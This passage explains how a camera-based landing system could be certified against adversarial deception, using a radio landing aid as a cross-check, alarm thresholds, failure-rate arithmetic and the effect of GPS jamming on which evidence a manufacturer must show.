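Suppose the aircraft also has a radio landing aid that the board or light cannot affect, and the typical sideways error is 1 meter for the camera and 3 meters for the radio. If the errors are independent, the typical difference between the two readings is √(1² + 3²), or 3.2 meters. An alarm set at five times this value, or 16 meters, would catch the false position. An attacker could still introduce an error of up to about 16 meters, which leaves 2.5 meters for wind and steering errors. A designer might want a more accurate radio aid or a lower threshold, though a lower threshold would cause more false alarms.

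Suppose an aircraft's camera and radio aid each give a dangerous reading on one approach in 100,000, independently of each other. Without an attack, both fail on the same approach about once in ten billion approaches. If an attacker deceives the camera every time, that rate rises to one in 100,000, because the aircraft still has the radio aid. An aircraft with only a camera would have no protection against this attack.

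The camera-only system would have trouble meeting ordinary safety rules even without an attacker. If an undetected error would be catastrophic, a rate of one in 100,000 approaches is thousands of times the usual target. Those rules would therefore push an airliner's manufacturer toward a second source, whether or not certification required resistance to attacks. Such a requirement would matter more for smaller aircraft with less demanding targets, and for landings in which the pilot is supposed to catch the camera's mistakes.

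A reasonable requirement would use the same physical threats for both designs but call for different evidence. With the radio aid, the network would be allowed to make some mistakes, but the manufacturer would run closed-loop tests to show that the system rejects dangerous camera readings and can then land or go around safely. Without the radio aid, the manufacturer would have to show that a thorough search, by people who know the network, finds no permitted scene that causes an undetected error above the safe limit. If the search found one, the regulator could restrict the system to conditions in which the pilot can see the runway early enough to take over.

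The easier requirement applies only if the second source remains available. If that source were GPS instead of a radio landing aid, an attacker could jam the signal and leave the system with only its camera. Based on natural failure rates, losing GPS while facing a misleading runway scene would be an unlikely coincidence, but an attacker can arrange both. A system that continues to land by camera after losing its second source should therefore meet the camera-only requirement. A system that always goes around after that loss would not need to, provided it can climb and reach another airport without either source.
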